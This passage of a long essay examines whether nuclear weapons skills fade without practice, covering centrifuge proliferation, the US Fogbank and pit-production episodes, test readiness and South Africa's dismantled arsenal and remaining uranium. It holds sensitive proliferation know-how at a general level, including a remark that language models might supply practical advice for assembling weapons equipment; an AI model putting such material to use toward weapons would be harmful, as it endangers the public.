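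Nautilus concludes that the limiting factor was fissile material, not know-how. The experiment doesn't support a conclusion that broad, because it tested only one kind of know-how. It does show that by the 1960s a few able people could do much of the theoretical design by reading and calculating. Oppenheimer's wartime guess that half a dozen theorists would be enough therefore seems fairly accurate. Most of the 3,000 people at Los Alamos were there for reasons other than theoretical design.

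### Small teams and centrifuges

MacKenzie and Spinardi hoped that other countries would notice a state making new fissile material, because the effort would be so large. The nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp thinks this is out of date. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argued that nearly every state can now build basic gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, without foreign help or export-controlled equipment.

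*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp's comparison of wartime enrichment, which used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit, with the centrifuge plants possible by the 1960s. A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could by then build a plant that fit in a school cafeteria and produced enough material for one bomb a year. Officials had worried about this early on. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) reproduces a report in which an American contractor judged that a small secret plant "would not be too difficult" to build, although it meant solving complex technical problems.

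Kemp based his argument on the history of centrifuge programmes in about twenty countries and on interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen. By his count, thirteen of twenty states managed without outside help. Some teams were tiny. Australia's started in the 1960s with two people and had no more than six researchers during its first three years.

*Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012) recounts how the Manhattan Project at first favoured centrifuges, spent heavily on them and gave up in 1944. In the early 1950s Gernot Zippe, an Austrian held prisoner in the Soviet Union, and his colleagues made them work with a few modest changes based on prewar engineering. After his release in 1956, Zippe demonstrated the machine around Europe and the United States and spent time at the American laboratory that had failed with it. When the American government tried to make the technology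 secret again in 1960, European scientists were already working on it.

Zippe's tour, like the visits through which Collins's laser builders learned, suggests that personal contact helped. But the improvements were simple enough to describe in a report, and most later programmes had no such visitor. The wartime team had mainly lacked a few good ideas. Unlike a machinist's manual skill, an idea can be written down and used by others without repeating the years of failure.

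Kemp allows one large exception, which is that a state must know how to run a research programme. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that he thinks Libya's own political and bureaucratic institutions held it back, and possibly Iraq's did too. This is close to what the sociologists say about organisation. It also means that a disarmed great power, which would presumably still run large civilian research programmes, would have less trouble than Libya did.

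Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, broadly agrees with Kemp. But he points out in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that export controls still slow a programme down, because engineers have to develop the machines and find the faults themselves, and that they can keep a state from building the best machines. Iran met such faults even with plenty of written information. Carrigan describes how many of its centrifuges went out of balance and destroyed themselves until engineers traced the problem to the way technicians handled parts during assembly. This was real tacit knowledge, but lacking it was not much of an obstacle, since Iran lost a number of machines and probably some weeks before learning it.

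Kemp's evidence is about enriching uranium, so it does not show how hard it is to design or manufacture a weapon. Many of the countries he counts, such as Italy and Sweden, also had strong engineering industries. Even so, his argument weakens an important part of the case for uninvention. A centrifuge plant is small and hard to detect from a distance. If a state can make new material in secret, the years it spends learning to build a weapon give other governments no extra warning, because they do not know it has begun.

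### Buying the skill in a box

Engineers can also buy a machine instead of learning a skill, as laboratories that copy DNA now do. Sociologists call this black boxing, because the buyer can use the machine without understanding how it works. In the 1930s, physicists who wanted a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, usually needed help from somebody trained at Berkeley, where Ernest Lawrence had invented it. Dennis notes that a leading experimenter in Washington brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure his cyclotron would work. Companies now buy sophisticated accelerators for industrial use.

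Bomb design has changed in a similar way. At Los Alamos a group of women, many of them married to the scientists, spent weeks working through the arithmetic of implosion on mechanical calculators. Each did one operation, such as adding, multiplying or cubing, and passed the result to the next. A cheap computer can now do all of it, and companies sell programs descended from those of the weapons laboratories. Specialised equipment for workshops and explosives trials is also on the market, though it is harder to buy without attracting attention.

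Buyers still have to choose the right machines, make them work together and notice when the results are wrong. Language models might supply some of the practical advice these tasks require, which would extend black boxing further.

Libya tried to buy nearly everything it needed, and A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold nuclear technology abroad, apparently promised it a complete system for producing nuclear weapons. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used it, and notes that the country had already bought advanced conventional weapons that its forces could not operate. If the system had arrived, Libya would have depended on Khan for every skill it lacked, and he could have raised his price or sold it faulty parts. Other governments might also have sabotaged the equipment before it reached Libya.

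A former nuclear power in a disarmed world would need to buy less from abroad, because its civilian industries would already own many of the machines. Foreign intelligence services would therefore have fewer suspicious orders to notice.

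## How fast weapons skills fade when practice stops

The best evidence of how quickly an experienced country loses weapons skills comes from the United States. It has stopped several kinds of weapons work, for periods ranging from three years to more than thirty, and its auditors have published much of what went wrong. It has never stopped all weapons work at once, so each case concerns the loss of one skill while the rest of the weapons complex stayed open.

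### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

In 1958 the Soviet Union announced it would stop testing nuclear weapons, and the United States and Britain joined it. The pause lasted just under three years. American designers kept working, but without new test data to correct their computer codes, they came to trust the codes too much.

According to *Tickling the Sleeping Dragon's Tail* (Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich, 2021), a study for the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, scientists found after the moratorium that one high-yield bomb did not meet the standard for preventing an accidental nuclear explosion. Several other weapons were in doubt. The study does not link these problems to the codes, but overconfident designers could miss faults of this kind.

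The moratorium also damaged the ability to carry out tests, and how much of that ability a country lost evidently depended on what its staff did during the three years. The Americans had let experienced test staff move to other work, and reassembling them took what Frankel and colleagues call "heroic efforts". The United States managed an underground test within two weeks of the Soviet return to testing in September 1961, but it did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962, and because planning was hurried it failed to collect some of the data it wanted. Soviet staff had kept planning throughout the pause, and they tested within two days of the announcement that it was over.

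### The factories that closed

After the Cold War, American leaders lost interest in nuclear weapons. Ritchie writes that the subject became a second- or third-order priority in the Pentagon and that nuclear work no longer helped officers' careers. In 1996 Congress was worried enough to set up a commission on maintaining weapons expertise. Over the next few years, official reviews criticised the Department of Energy, which runs the weapons complex, for poor management and difficulty filling senior posts. Critics called the decline "erosion by design", meaning that officials were deliberately shrinking the complex, and warned that it would end in unilateral disarmament.

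The most important closure came earlier, at Rocky Flats, near Denver. The plant made the pits for American warheads until 1989, when production stopped after federal agents raided it over environmental crimes. The closure also ended production of the W88, a warhead for submarine missiles. Officials estimated that moving the work elsewhere would take at least twelve years. Los Alamos made the replacement pit that passed review in 2007.

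Los Alamos then made about thirty pits in several years, whereas Rocky Flats had made more than a thousand a year at its peak. In 2013 the laboratory halted much of its plutonium work because of weaknesses in its safety procedures. It completed the first pit for a new warhead, the W87-1, in October 2024. The law requires 80 pits a year by 2030, but the government has said it will miss that target. In 2026 Los Alamos was still the country's only source of new pits, because a second plant, in South Carolina, was not due to be finished until the 2030s. The government expects the two sites to cost tens of billions of dollars.

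Forgetting explains only part of the 35 years it took to recover this skill. For most of that time the United States was building no new warheads and had thousands of spare pits from old ones, so it had little reason to hurry, and the new safety rules also slowed the work. It made acceptable pits in 2007 but then had to build up production again, which suggests that a small, occasional effort is not enough to maintain a factory's skills.

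In 1994, managers at Y-12, the Tennessee plant that makes uranium parts for warheads, shut down uranium processing because staff had violated safety controls, not because they had forgotten how to make the parts. Processing did not restart until the late 1990s. An organisation can thus lose years of production while its workers still have their skills, and more of those workers leave as the shutdown goes on.

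The refurbishment of the W87, the first warhead in a new programme, ran about two years late and more than $300 million over budget, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by GAO, the audit agency that works for Congress. GAO mainly blamed poor management, but also the difficulty of restarting neglected factories and training technicians. The government's own review of the W87 warned that "we did it before so we can do it again" was often a false assumption.

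A store of old parts can hide such losses for a long time. When engineers refurbished the B61 bomb in the 2000s, they needed a plastic that the complex no longer made. They tried to develop a substitute, overspent by $11 million and failed. After the military relaxed a requirement, they could use the original plastic, which they took from other B61 bombs that the United States was dismantling. Y-12 likewise relied on old supplies of another warhead material for two decades. According to the Department of Energy's *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (2026), the plant received approval to make it again only in November 2026, after experts from Livermore and Los Alamos had checked the process and the product.

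### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, another warhead for submarine missiles. The United States made it in the 1980s, stopped in the early 1990s and later dismantled the factory, leaving only a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for warheads, began planning to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank. GAO found that by then NNSA had few records of how to make it, and nearly everyone who knew how had retired or left.

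The NNSA recognised the danger and made a sensible plan. It would build a new factory early, practise in the pilot plant during construction and develop an easier material in case Fogbank failed. All three parts went wrong:

- Managers allowed two years for relearning the process, starting in March 2005, but the factory opened about a year late. It was the first new production building at Y-12 for thirty years, and the contractor and the government disagreed about which safety rules applied.
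- Work in the pilot plant stopped in 2003 because the agency had moved the money to other warheads. It resumed in 2004, and staff found that certain techniques greatly affected the quality of the product, but they did less of this work than planned.
- The agency dropped the alternative material in 2000, partly because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again, having made it before.

In March 2007 the agency found problems with its final batches of Fogbank. An emergency effort called Code Blue failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million, of which $22 million went on fixing Fogbank, $23 million on reviving the alternative, and $24 million on keeping the warhead assembly plant ready during the delay.

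In a statement reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the NNSA said that it had never lost the recipe, although retirements had complicated the work. A spokesman nevertheless told the Los Angeles Times, in *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters*, that keeping experienced scientists and training new ones was "an ongoing concern". The agency had obvious reasons to deny a loss of skill during a dispute over its competence. But a 2009 article in a journal from its own Los Alamos laboratory, described in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, acknowledged that almost all institutional knowledge of Fogbank had gone. Scientists eventually discovered that the original makers had not fully understood why their process worked, so better records would have helped but would still have been incomplete.

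The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which favours arms reductions, argued that GAO had found bad management rather than missing expertise. The dates partly support this. The new factory opened in about March 2006 and was making good Fogbank by spring 2008, so relearning took roughly the two years managers had allowed. GAO itself noted that the year lost in opening the factory almost exactly matched the warhead's one-year delay. But the agency would not have needed two years of practice if the skill had survived.

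Fogbank is the most famous example of forgetting in the nuclear weapons complex, and it cost fairly little. The extra $69 million, which excludes the cost of the factory, was about 2 per cent of the $3.1 billion the agency expected in 2009 to spend on refurbishing the W76. The episode is good evidence that a country can lose the skill to make a part it once made routinely, and equally good evidence that a country with money, working laboratories and a sample of the original can relearn it.

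### Could the United States still test?

The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests, the last of them in September 1992. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected the treaty three years later. To reassure sceptics, President Clinton had promised to keep the ability to test again, and a 1993 directive required the Department of Energy to be ready within 24 to 36 months of an order. President George W. Bush's administration set a goal of 18 months but never made it binding. In 2017 the department divided the requirement into three:

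| Kind of test | Official time to prepare |
|---|---|
| Simple test, with few instruments and some safety and environmental rules waived | 6 to 10 months |
| Fully instrumented test of an existing weapon | 24 to 36 months |
| Test to develop a new capability | 60 months |

The simple test would show little more than whether a weapon exploded, which might be enough for a government wanting to send a political message. Designers would need the instrumented test to learn why a weapon behaved as it did.

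Besides setting deadlines, the government kept laboratory staff at the Nevada test site, ran exercises and maintained a list of retired people it could recall. It also paid for subcritical experiments, in which scientists study plutonium under extreme pressure without a self-sustaining chain reaction. Even so, Frankel and colleagues doubted the country's readiness in 2021. More than 7,000 people had worked at the test site at its peak, supported by over 100,000 in industry, and nearly all had gone. Much of the equipment was obsolete, and some had been sold for scrap or salvaged for other uses.

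Outsiders would hardly think of many of the lost skills, such as sealing the explosion underground and protecting instruments from electrical interference. Staff had written little of this down, and every test site had different rock. Even experienced teams made mistakes. In 1970 an underground test called Baneberry threw radioactive debris into the air through a crack nobody had detected. John Hopkins, who once led nuclear testing at Los Alamos, concluded that "there is essentially no test readiness" and that the country would have to reinvent the whole process. The Stimson Center (2025), a research group that opposes new tests, also reported that facilities and the ability to test had declined significantly since 1992.

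Hopkins had spent his career on testing and worried that the arsenal was becoming unreliable, so he had reasons to stress the loss of skills. Frankel and colleagues are more persuasive because they wanted the country to prepare for tests but recommended against conducting any. Their doubts apply mainly to instrumented tests, and the only way to settle them would be to conduct one.

Testing also depends on many people being ready together. Ritchie cites an American Air Force officer, Geoffrey Steeves, who counted fifteen specialities in an underground test. If each had a 95 per cent chance of being ready on time, and their problems were unrelated, the chance that all fifteen would be ready would be only 46 per cent:

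0.95^15 ≈ 0.46

A government could therefore keep most of its experts in good practice and still miss its deadline.

Ritchie takes this as a warning to anyone who, like Schell, expects disarmed states to stay ready to rebuild their weapons. The United States had a large budget, an arsenal that might one day need testing and a legal duty to preserve its ability to test, yet that ability withered.

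On 29 October 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would resume testing nuclear weapons "immediately" and "on an equal basis" with Russia and China (BISI, *From Ground Zero to Zeroes and Ones*). It was not clear what he meant. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in the podcast episode *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that he had given the task to the Pentagon, but the Department of Energy tests nuclear weapons and does so constantly without nuclear explosions. Some people thought he meant missiles. A few days later, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

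Specialists interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) warned that other countries would follow an American test with their own and use them to catch up. China has tested only 45 times, so it probably has more to learn from another explosion than the United States does. Supporters and opponents debated testing again at a December symposium, published by the National Institute for Public Policy as *Should the United States Resume Nuclear Testing?* (2026).

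The official ten-month limit for a simple test ran out at the end of August 2026. A September Wall Street Journal article, reposted by nuclear-news as *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (2026), still described the purpose of new research as keeping weapons reliable without returning to explosive tests. Later that month, the NNSA set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests, according to the Department of Energy's *NNSA Conducts Nonproliferation Experiment to Strengthen America’s Nuclear Explosion Detection Capabilities* (2026). The administration does not seem to have ordered a nuclear explosion, so we can't tell from these events whether the United States could have met the deadline.

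### Replacing tests with computers and lasers

The US stockpile stewardship programme, which began in the mid-1990s, had to keep weapons scientists in practice as well as maintain the weapons. Supporters estimated that it would cost $4–5 billion a year for ten years, about as much as the testing programme it replaced, but the money paid for a different set of skills.

Each of the three weapons laboratories received a supercomputer and a major new facility. Los Alamos got a machine that takes X-ray images of imitation weapons as they implode. Livermore got the National Ignition Facility, where 192 laser beams compress small targets to reproduce some of the conditions in a nuclear explosion. Sandia, which designs the non-nuclear parts, got a plant for making specialised electronics. Every year the laboratory directors must tell the president whether each type of weapon is safe and reliable,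 and whether they need a nuclear test to be sure.

The W76 is one way to check whether this investment improved the scientists' judgement. In 2000 scientists at Los Alamos could not show convincingly with computer models that the alternative to Fogbank would behave the same way, and the Navy preferred Fogbank, which had worked in nuclear tests. By 2007 the models had improved enough for the laboratory to expect to certify the alternative without a nuclear test. Better computers had replaced some of what designers used to learn from explosions, though the laboratory still relied on old test results to check its models.

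It is harder to tell whether stewardship has preserved real confidence in the arsenal. By 2021 the programme had run for more than 25 years without officials declaring a need for a nuclear test. But the directors who certify the weapons lead laboratories that depend on the programme for money, which Frankel and colleagues saw as a conflict of interest. They noted that the laboratories quickly dropped their objections to a test ban once the government offered them new facilities. They wanted an independent body to review the annual assessments.

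Past experience gives some reason for caution. Caspar Weinberger, President Reagan's defence secretary, said that more than a third of the weapon designs introduced since 1958 had developed reliability problems, and that explosive tests had helped to find and correct three-quarters of them. He was defending the need for tests, and many of those weapons were new, whereas stewardship deals mostly with designs that have already worked. However, engineers have replaced parts of these weapons, and each change takes the weapons a little further from the versions that earlier engineers tested.

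Stewardship has also done less for skills that people learn by designing a weapon and seeing it fail. In *Tacit Knowledge Involvement in the Production of Nuclear Weapons*, a student paper, the American Air Force officer Buffett (2013) judged that neither working life nor record-keeping at Livermore did enough to pass on tacit knowledge before the last designers with test experience retired. She contrasted this with the nuclear power industry, which had held international meetings on the problem since 2004. The laboratories now take the problem more seriously. In a 2026 magazine, Los Alamos National Laboratory describes new ways of teaching about nuclear weapons and a research centre that preserves weapons records. Such efforts can save much relational knowledge, but they are less likely to reproduce a veteran's sense of when to distrust a calculation.

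### A model of forgetting

Economists have tried to measure how fast factories forget. A simple version of their model is:

E(t+1) = d × E(t) + q(t)

Here E(t) is the experience an organisation has built up by month t, d is the share it retains from one month to the next, and q(t) is what it produces that month. If d is 1, the organisation forgets nothing, and its experience is the total number of ships or aircraft it has built so far. If d is less than 1, old work counts for less than recent work, and when production stops, q is zero and experience shrinks by the same proportion every month.

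In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple applied a model of this kind to the American shipyards that built Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships of the Second World War. They estimated that a yard retained about 75 per cent of its experience each month, which would leave about 3 per cent after a year without production. Peter Thompson later examined fuller records and found much slower forgetting. In 2000 Lanier Benkard studied Lockheed's TriStar airliner, which took more labour per aircraft after production fell in the mid-1970s, even though Lockheed had already built more than a hundred. He estimated that the company retained about 96 per cent of its experience each month.

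With d at 0.96 and no production, the share that remains is:

after one year: 0.96^12 ≈ 61 per cent
after ten years: 0.96^120 ≈ 0.7 per cent

The model measures how efficiently people work, not whether they can do the job at all, so even a decade of loss at this rate need not amount to uninvention. If each doubling of experience cuts the labour needed per aircraft by 20 per cent, a traditional figure for the industry, a factory that lost 39 per cent of its experience would need about 17 per cent more labour per aircraft. One that lost more than 99 per cent would need almost five times as much. That increase could ruin an airliner business, but a government that wanted ten bombs might gladly accept it.

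In the model, even a little continued production preserves some experience. If a factory makes q units every month, its experience settles at q/(1 − d), or 25 months' output when d is 0.96. If production were cut by 90 per cent and held there, experience would eventually fall by 90 per cent too, then stay at that level.

Estimates from factories may exaggerate how fast a weapons laboratory loses skills. Aircraft plants lay off workers when orders fall, but laboratories usually keep their scientists for decades. If half of a laboratory's designers retire over fifteen years and nobody replaces them, the average loss is about 0.4 per cent a month, a tenth of Benkard's rate. Laboratories also never stop work completely, because they refurbish old warheads and run experiments.

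In other ways a laboratory is more vulnerable. A shipyard has thousands of welders, so its skill declines gradually, but a weapons complex may have only two or three people who understand a particular process. It may keep that skill intact for ten years and then lose nearly all of it when they retire. A laboratory that cannot test its weapons may also never discover that it has lost a skill, whereas a shipyard finds out when its next ship runs late. No single value of d can describe both a weapons designer's judgement and the manufacture of Fogbank.

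### What the United States could buy back

Skills in making particular materials and parts and in carrying out nuclear tests faded most. Designs, test data and the underlying physics survived, as did thousands of working warheads. The ability to analyse a weapon on a computer improved. Designers' judgement is the hardest to assess, because the best check on it would be a nuclear test, which the country has given up.

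With funding, the United States government recovered most of the manufacturing skill it seriously tried to restore, although this often took longer than planned. But conditions were unusually good. The country's laboratories stayed open, so other experts could help when a factory had trouble. Engineers could compare new material with old and take scarce parts from retired bombs. The country could also wait, because it had a large arsenal ready for use throughout.

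These advantages make the American record a poor guide to how quickly a disarmed state could rearm. Such a state would have no retired bombs to take apart, and if it had closed its laboratories, it would have to rebuild the organisation before it could recover the skills. But it could also waive safety rules and settle for a crude bomb.

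## South Africa: a dismantled arsenal and what remained

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also gave up nuclear weapons, but they had inherited theirs from the Soviet Union. Unlike the United States, South Africa stopped all its weapons work and shredded the drawings. If skill is lost without practice, South Africa should have lost much of it by now.

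### A programme of a few hundred people

The programme grew out of an interest in mining. In the 1960s American scientists were promoting nuclear explosions as a tool for large construction projects, and in 1971 South Africa's minister of mines approved research into them. In 1974 the prime minister, John Vorster, approved the development of a nuclear explosive and a test site.

Sources disagree about when South Africa's nuclear programme became a weapons programme. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, a chronology (Barletta and Ellington, 1999), collects the different dates. An American intelligence report gave 1973. F. W. de Klerk, the president who ended the programme, gave 1974, as did inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that checks nuclear material. Waldo Stumpf, who ran South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation, said the aim did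 not officially change until 1977. Officials at Armscor, the state arms manufacturer, said October 1978.

The disagreement is about intent. The scientists' work hardly depended on whether the explosive was meant for mining or for use as a weapon, and they finished their first full-scale device in 1977, at about the time Stumpf says the purpose changed. Stumpf also had some reason to prefer a late date, because his corporation had absorbed the agency that did the early work. The early 1970s are the better starting point for measuring how long a country needs to build a bomb.

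The 1977 device lacked only its highly enriched uranium (HEU). A small team had developed the mechanism in about five years, starting in 1972. The pilot enrichment plant, the Y Plant, produced its first small quantity of HEU in January 1978, but broke down in August 1979 and produced no more until July 1981. After that, South Africa completed a weapon roughly every eighteen months, as fast as the plant could supply the HEU. Because HEU production limited the pace throughout, a better design or a stolen one would have brought the arsenal forward very little.

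South Africa had a crude device nearly eight years before it had a dependable one. Armscor's engineers later judged that the first device to receive HEU, in November 1979, did not give enough assurance that it would explode when intended and not by accident. They finished the first weapon that met their own standards in August 1987. Some of the delay came from waiting for uranium and moving the work to a new factory, but the gap is consistent with the suspicion that a desperate government could have a device that might work years before it had one its air force would trust.

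By the end of the programme, South Africa had six complete weapons, all of the simple gun type, and a seventh with its uranium core and some of its other parts. About 1,000 people worked on the programme over its life, and about 400 at its peak. In a conference talk, Stumpf (1995) put the total cost at less than 680 million rand over ten years, or about $200 million. He concluded that any reasonably advanced industrial country could enrich uranium and build unsophisticated weapons.

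Under a strategy approved in 1978, the government would at first neither confirm nor deny that it had nuclear weapons. If Soviet-backed forces threatened its territory, it would privately tell the United States and perhaps others, hoping they would step in. If they did not, it would reveal the weapons publicly or explode one underground. The government did not plan to use the weapons in battle, and it never went beyond the first stage of the strategy.

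### Why it ended

South Africa's rulers had felt besieged. Cuban troops had been arriving in neighbouring Angola since 1975, eventually reaching 50,000, and much of the world was cutting off arms and nuclear trade because of apartheid. Stumpf argued that this isolation backfired because the United States, by refusing to deliver reactor fuel that South Africa had already paid for, lost what little influence it had over the programme. He was an official judging his own government's critics, but he was probably right that sanctions have little influence on a country with nothing left to lose from them.

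In December 1988 South Africa, Cuba and Angola signed an agreement for Cuban troops to leave Angola. Namibia, which South Africa had occupied, was on its way to independence, and Soviet power was waning. De Klerk took office in September 1989 and told his advisers that ending the country's isolation required dismantling both apartheid and the bomb.

Many people have suspected another motive, that a white government did not want to leave nuclear weapons to its black-led successor. The two explanations are compatible, and neither involves the weapons wearing out or the staff losing their skills. In the late 1980s Armscor was preparing to replace all seven devices with improved ones by 2000.

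### Taking the weapons apart

In November 1989 a committee of officials recommended dismantling the arsenal, and the cabinet agreed. The Y Plant closed on 1 February 1990. De Klerk issued the written order on 26 February, and Stumpf, who chaired the committee in charge of the work, treats that date as the programme's official end.

De Klerk's committee had to take apart the weapons, melt down and recast the uranium, clean or convert the factories, and destroy the remaining parts and the technical records. He also appointed a retired physicist, Wynand Mouton, to audit the work.

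The committee could have disarmed the country quickly by first destroying one half of every weapon. De Klerk chose instead to take the weapons apart one at a time, starting in July 1990, so South Africa had a usable weapon until it reached the last one. Mouton also thought the slower method would help the staff get used to the idea that the programme was over. The staff had built the weapons, and the government needed their skill to take them apart safely.

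The uranium travelled by night to the Atomic Energy Corporation's site at Pelindaba, near Pretoria. According to an account reprinted in the online Nuclear Weapon Archive, Armscor first posted military guards along the road but withdrew them because local people began asking what was going on. The last shipment arrived on the night of 5 to 6 September 1991.

South Africa had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty eight weeks earlier, on 10 July. De Klerk later told parliament, not quite accurately, that the whole arsenal was gone before the country joined. But the uranium reached Pelindaba before 16 September, when South Africa signed the agreement that let inspectors in.

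Officials kept the old programme secret even then. Workers at the weapons factory took out walls and broke up a concrete floor to remove traces of uranium, so that Armscor could plausibly deny what the building had been for. Several of those involved did not expect the truth ever to come out. The treaty did not require a new member to declare weapons it no longer had, but inspectors soon became suspicious because they found about 400 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, which South Africa had never admitted to seeking.

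Staff destroyed the records last. In 1992 they began shredding drawings and photographs and breaking up the remaining components. With the African National Congress pressing for the full story, de Klerk told parliament on 24 March 1993 that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them. That same day, officials destroyed the last papers on how the government had made its nuclear policy. They were still destroying minor components in 1994.

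Few governments have tried as hard as South Africa's to destroy explicit knowledge of nuclear weapons, but many of the people who had worked on the programme outlived the documents. Most of the debate about uninvention concerns the opposite case, in which documents survive and people may not be able to use them.

### Checking the story without the files

From November 1991 the IAEA had to establish whether South Africa had declared all its nuclear material. After de Klerk's speech it also had to establish whether the country had really dismantled its weapons.

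The first job was a problem in accounting. An enrichment plant splits natural uranium into a small enriched part and a large depleted part, and the amount of uranium-235 has to balance:

uranium-235 put in = uranium-235 in the enriched product + uranium-235 in the depleted uranium + losses

If South Africa had hidden some HEU, the right-hand side would come up short. But a shortfall would have been hard to detect, because the plant had filled more than 270 cylinders with depleted uranium, which together held far more uranium-235 than the HEU did. Depleted uranium is worth so little that nobody had measured the contents accurately. If the cylinders held 2,000 kilograms of uranium-235 and inspectors could measure this to within 2 per cent, the uncertainty would be 40 kilograms, more than the 25 kilograms that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb.

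In 1992 the uranium balance came up short. Inspectors then went through thousands of the plant's daily records to establish when it had run, when it had stopped and what it could have produced. According to PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, which records the recollections of former inspectors, these records survived only because staff had broken the rules by keeping fifteen years of them. The inspectors it recorded also said they had the ink and paper tested to check the records' age. In September 1993, after 21 months of work, the IAEA's director general reported that it was "reasonable to conclude" that the uranium balance was consistent.

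The second job went faster, partly because South Africa had promised inspectors access anywhere, at any time, within reason. They examined the former weapons sites, interviewed staff and watched workers fill the two test shafts in the Kalahari Desert with concrete. On 19 August 1994, according to South African History Online, the agency confirmed that South Africa had dismantled all six weapons and the unfinished seventh.

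The task depended heavily on South Africa's openness, and an unwilling government could have made it close to impossible. Even so, the destroyed papers left gaps, and historians still cannot say how much South Africa's weapons scientists worked with Israel's. In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic that several US agencies took for a nuclear test. Stumpf answered that South Africa had no complete weapon until that November. His answer is persuasive, but outsiders have few documents to check it against.

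Inspectors also had no way to prove that nobody had kept a copy of the drawings. Counting can reveal missing uranium because the starting amount is known, but a hidden photocopy would leave no gap in the records. Tazaki, Kimura and colleagues at the Japan Atomic Energy Agency concluded in *Research on Factor Analysis and Technical Process for Achieving Denuclearization* (2022) that inspectors should work alongside the dismantling instead of arriving afterwards. That would have made South Africa's account easier to confirm, though it would have meant showing foreigners the insides of nuclear weapons.

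### The uranium

South Africa still has much of the uranium from its bombs. The exact amount is secret, and published figures vary widely. A page from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, gives about 185 pounds (84 kilograms) for 2015. *US unease about nuclear weapons fuel takes aim at a South African vault*, by the journalists Birch and Smith (2015), gives roughly 485 pounds (220 kilograms).

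The most careful estimate supports the journalists. Albright (2015), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa*, started from how much HEU the Y Plant had made and then worked out from the published running history of South Africa's research reactor how much of it the reactor had used up. His main figures are:

| HEU | Kilograms |
|---|---|
| Made by the Y Plant in total | About 990 |
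| Sent to the weapons programme | About 478 |
| In the seven weapon cores when the programme ended | About 385 |
| Left at the end of 2014, in all forms | 700–750 |
| Of that, unused and enriched to 80 or 90 per cent | 220–250 |

The total for 2014 is larger than the amount sent to the weapons programme because it includes spent fuel and uranium enriched to lower levels for other purposes. The material in the last row matters most for rearming, since it would be enough for about four weapons at the rate the old programme used uranium. Much of the rest of the bomb uranium had gone into the research reactor, which makes isotopes for hospitals.

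The stock has probably changed little since 2014. The reactor had switched to less enriched fuel by then, and isotope production stopped using HEU in 2017, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Civilian HEU Reduction and Elimination Resource Collection* (2019). A minister confirmed in 2024 that the country still held HEU. In a reply published by People's Assembly, a site that tracks South Africa's parliament, the government said it had neither diluted the material nor sent it to the United States, and that the IAEA monitored it remotely around the clock.

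American officials have repeatedly asked South Africa for its highly enriched uranium (HEU), mostly because they fear theft. In November 2007 four armed men broke into Pelindaba, entered a control room, shot a worker and escaped, while a second group tried to get in elsewhere. They took no uranium, and the police never identified them. South African governments have kept the stock and regard it as a national asset. Diplomats have also used it as leverage, saying that countries with far more HEU in their weapons should get rid of theirs too.

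South Africa is hard to place on the scale of irreversibility, which runs from dismantling warheads to giving up the means of making them. It ranks fairly high because it converted its weapons factory to other work and dismantled the plant that made its weapons uranium. But it kept the uranium, which a state is supposed to give up at an earlier step.

### Enrichment returns

South Africa kept enriching uranium after it gave up the bomb. A larger plant, built to make fuel for the Koeberg power station, ran until March 1995 and closed because its product cost too much. Researchers worked on laser enrichment in the old Y Plant building. That work gradually ended too, and by 2019 the country had no working enrichment plant.

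World Nuclear News' *Joint venture to produce HALEU in South Africa* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a subsidiary of the American company ASP Isotopes and the state nuclear corporation agreed to build an enrichment plant at Pelindaba. The plant would make reactor fuel enriched to between 5 and 20 per cent, just below the level that counts as highly enriched uranium. ASP Isotopes traces its origins to the South African enrichment programme of the 1980s. Work has begun to refurbish a building at Pelindaba that housed an earlier test facility, and the subsidiary already has a customer. Slabbert's *Ramokgopa to publish science-based case for new nuclear reactors* (2026) reported the following month that the government's energy plans included re-entering nuclear fuel production.

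The companies have yet to enrich any uranium at the new plant, and a firm looking for investors has reason to advertise its heritage. Part of the technology is also newer than the bomb programme. Still, skills that began in a secret weapons effort seem to have survived for more than thirty years without a government maintaining them for military reasons, because people found other uses for them, such as separating isotopes for sale. MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded in 1995 that civil industry could preserve some of what a bomb requires, and South Africa is a good example.

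The new plant would be open to inspectors, and its owners have no evident interest in weapons. But enriching uranium to just under 20 per cent takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. If South Africa runs the plant for years, it will be technically closer to a bomb in the 2030s than it was in 2019, even if its intentions don't change.

### The people

The government made few special arrangements for the staff. It converted the Armscor factory to making conventional weapons and commercial products. Some of the engineers stayed on, and others lost their jobs. In 1993 parliament made it a crime for any South African citizen to help develop nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

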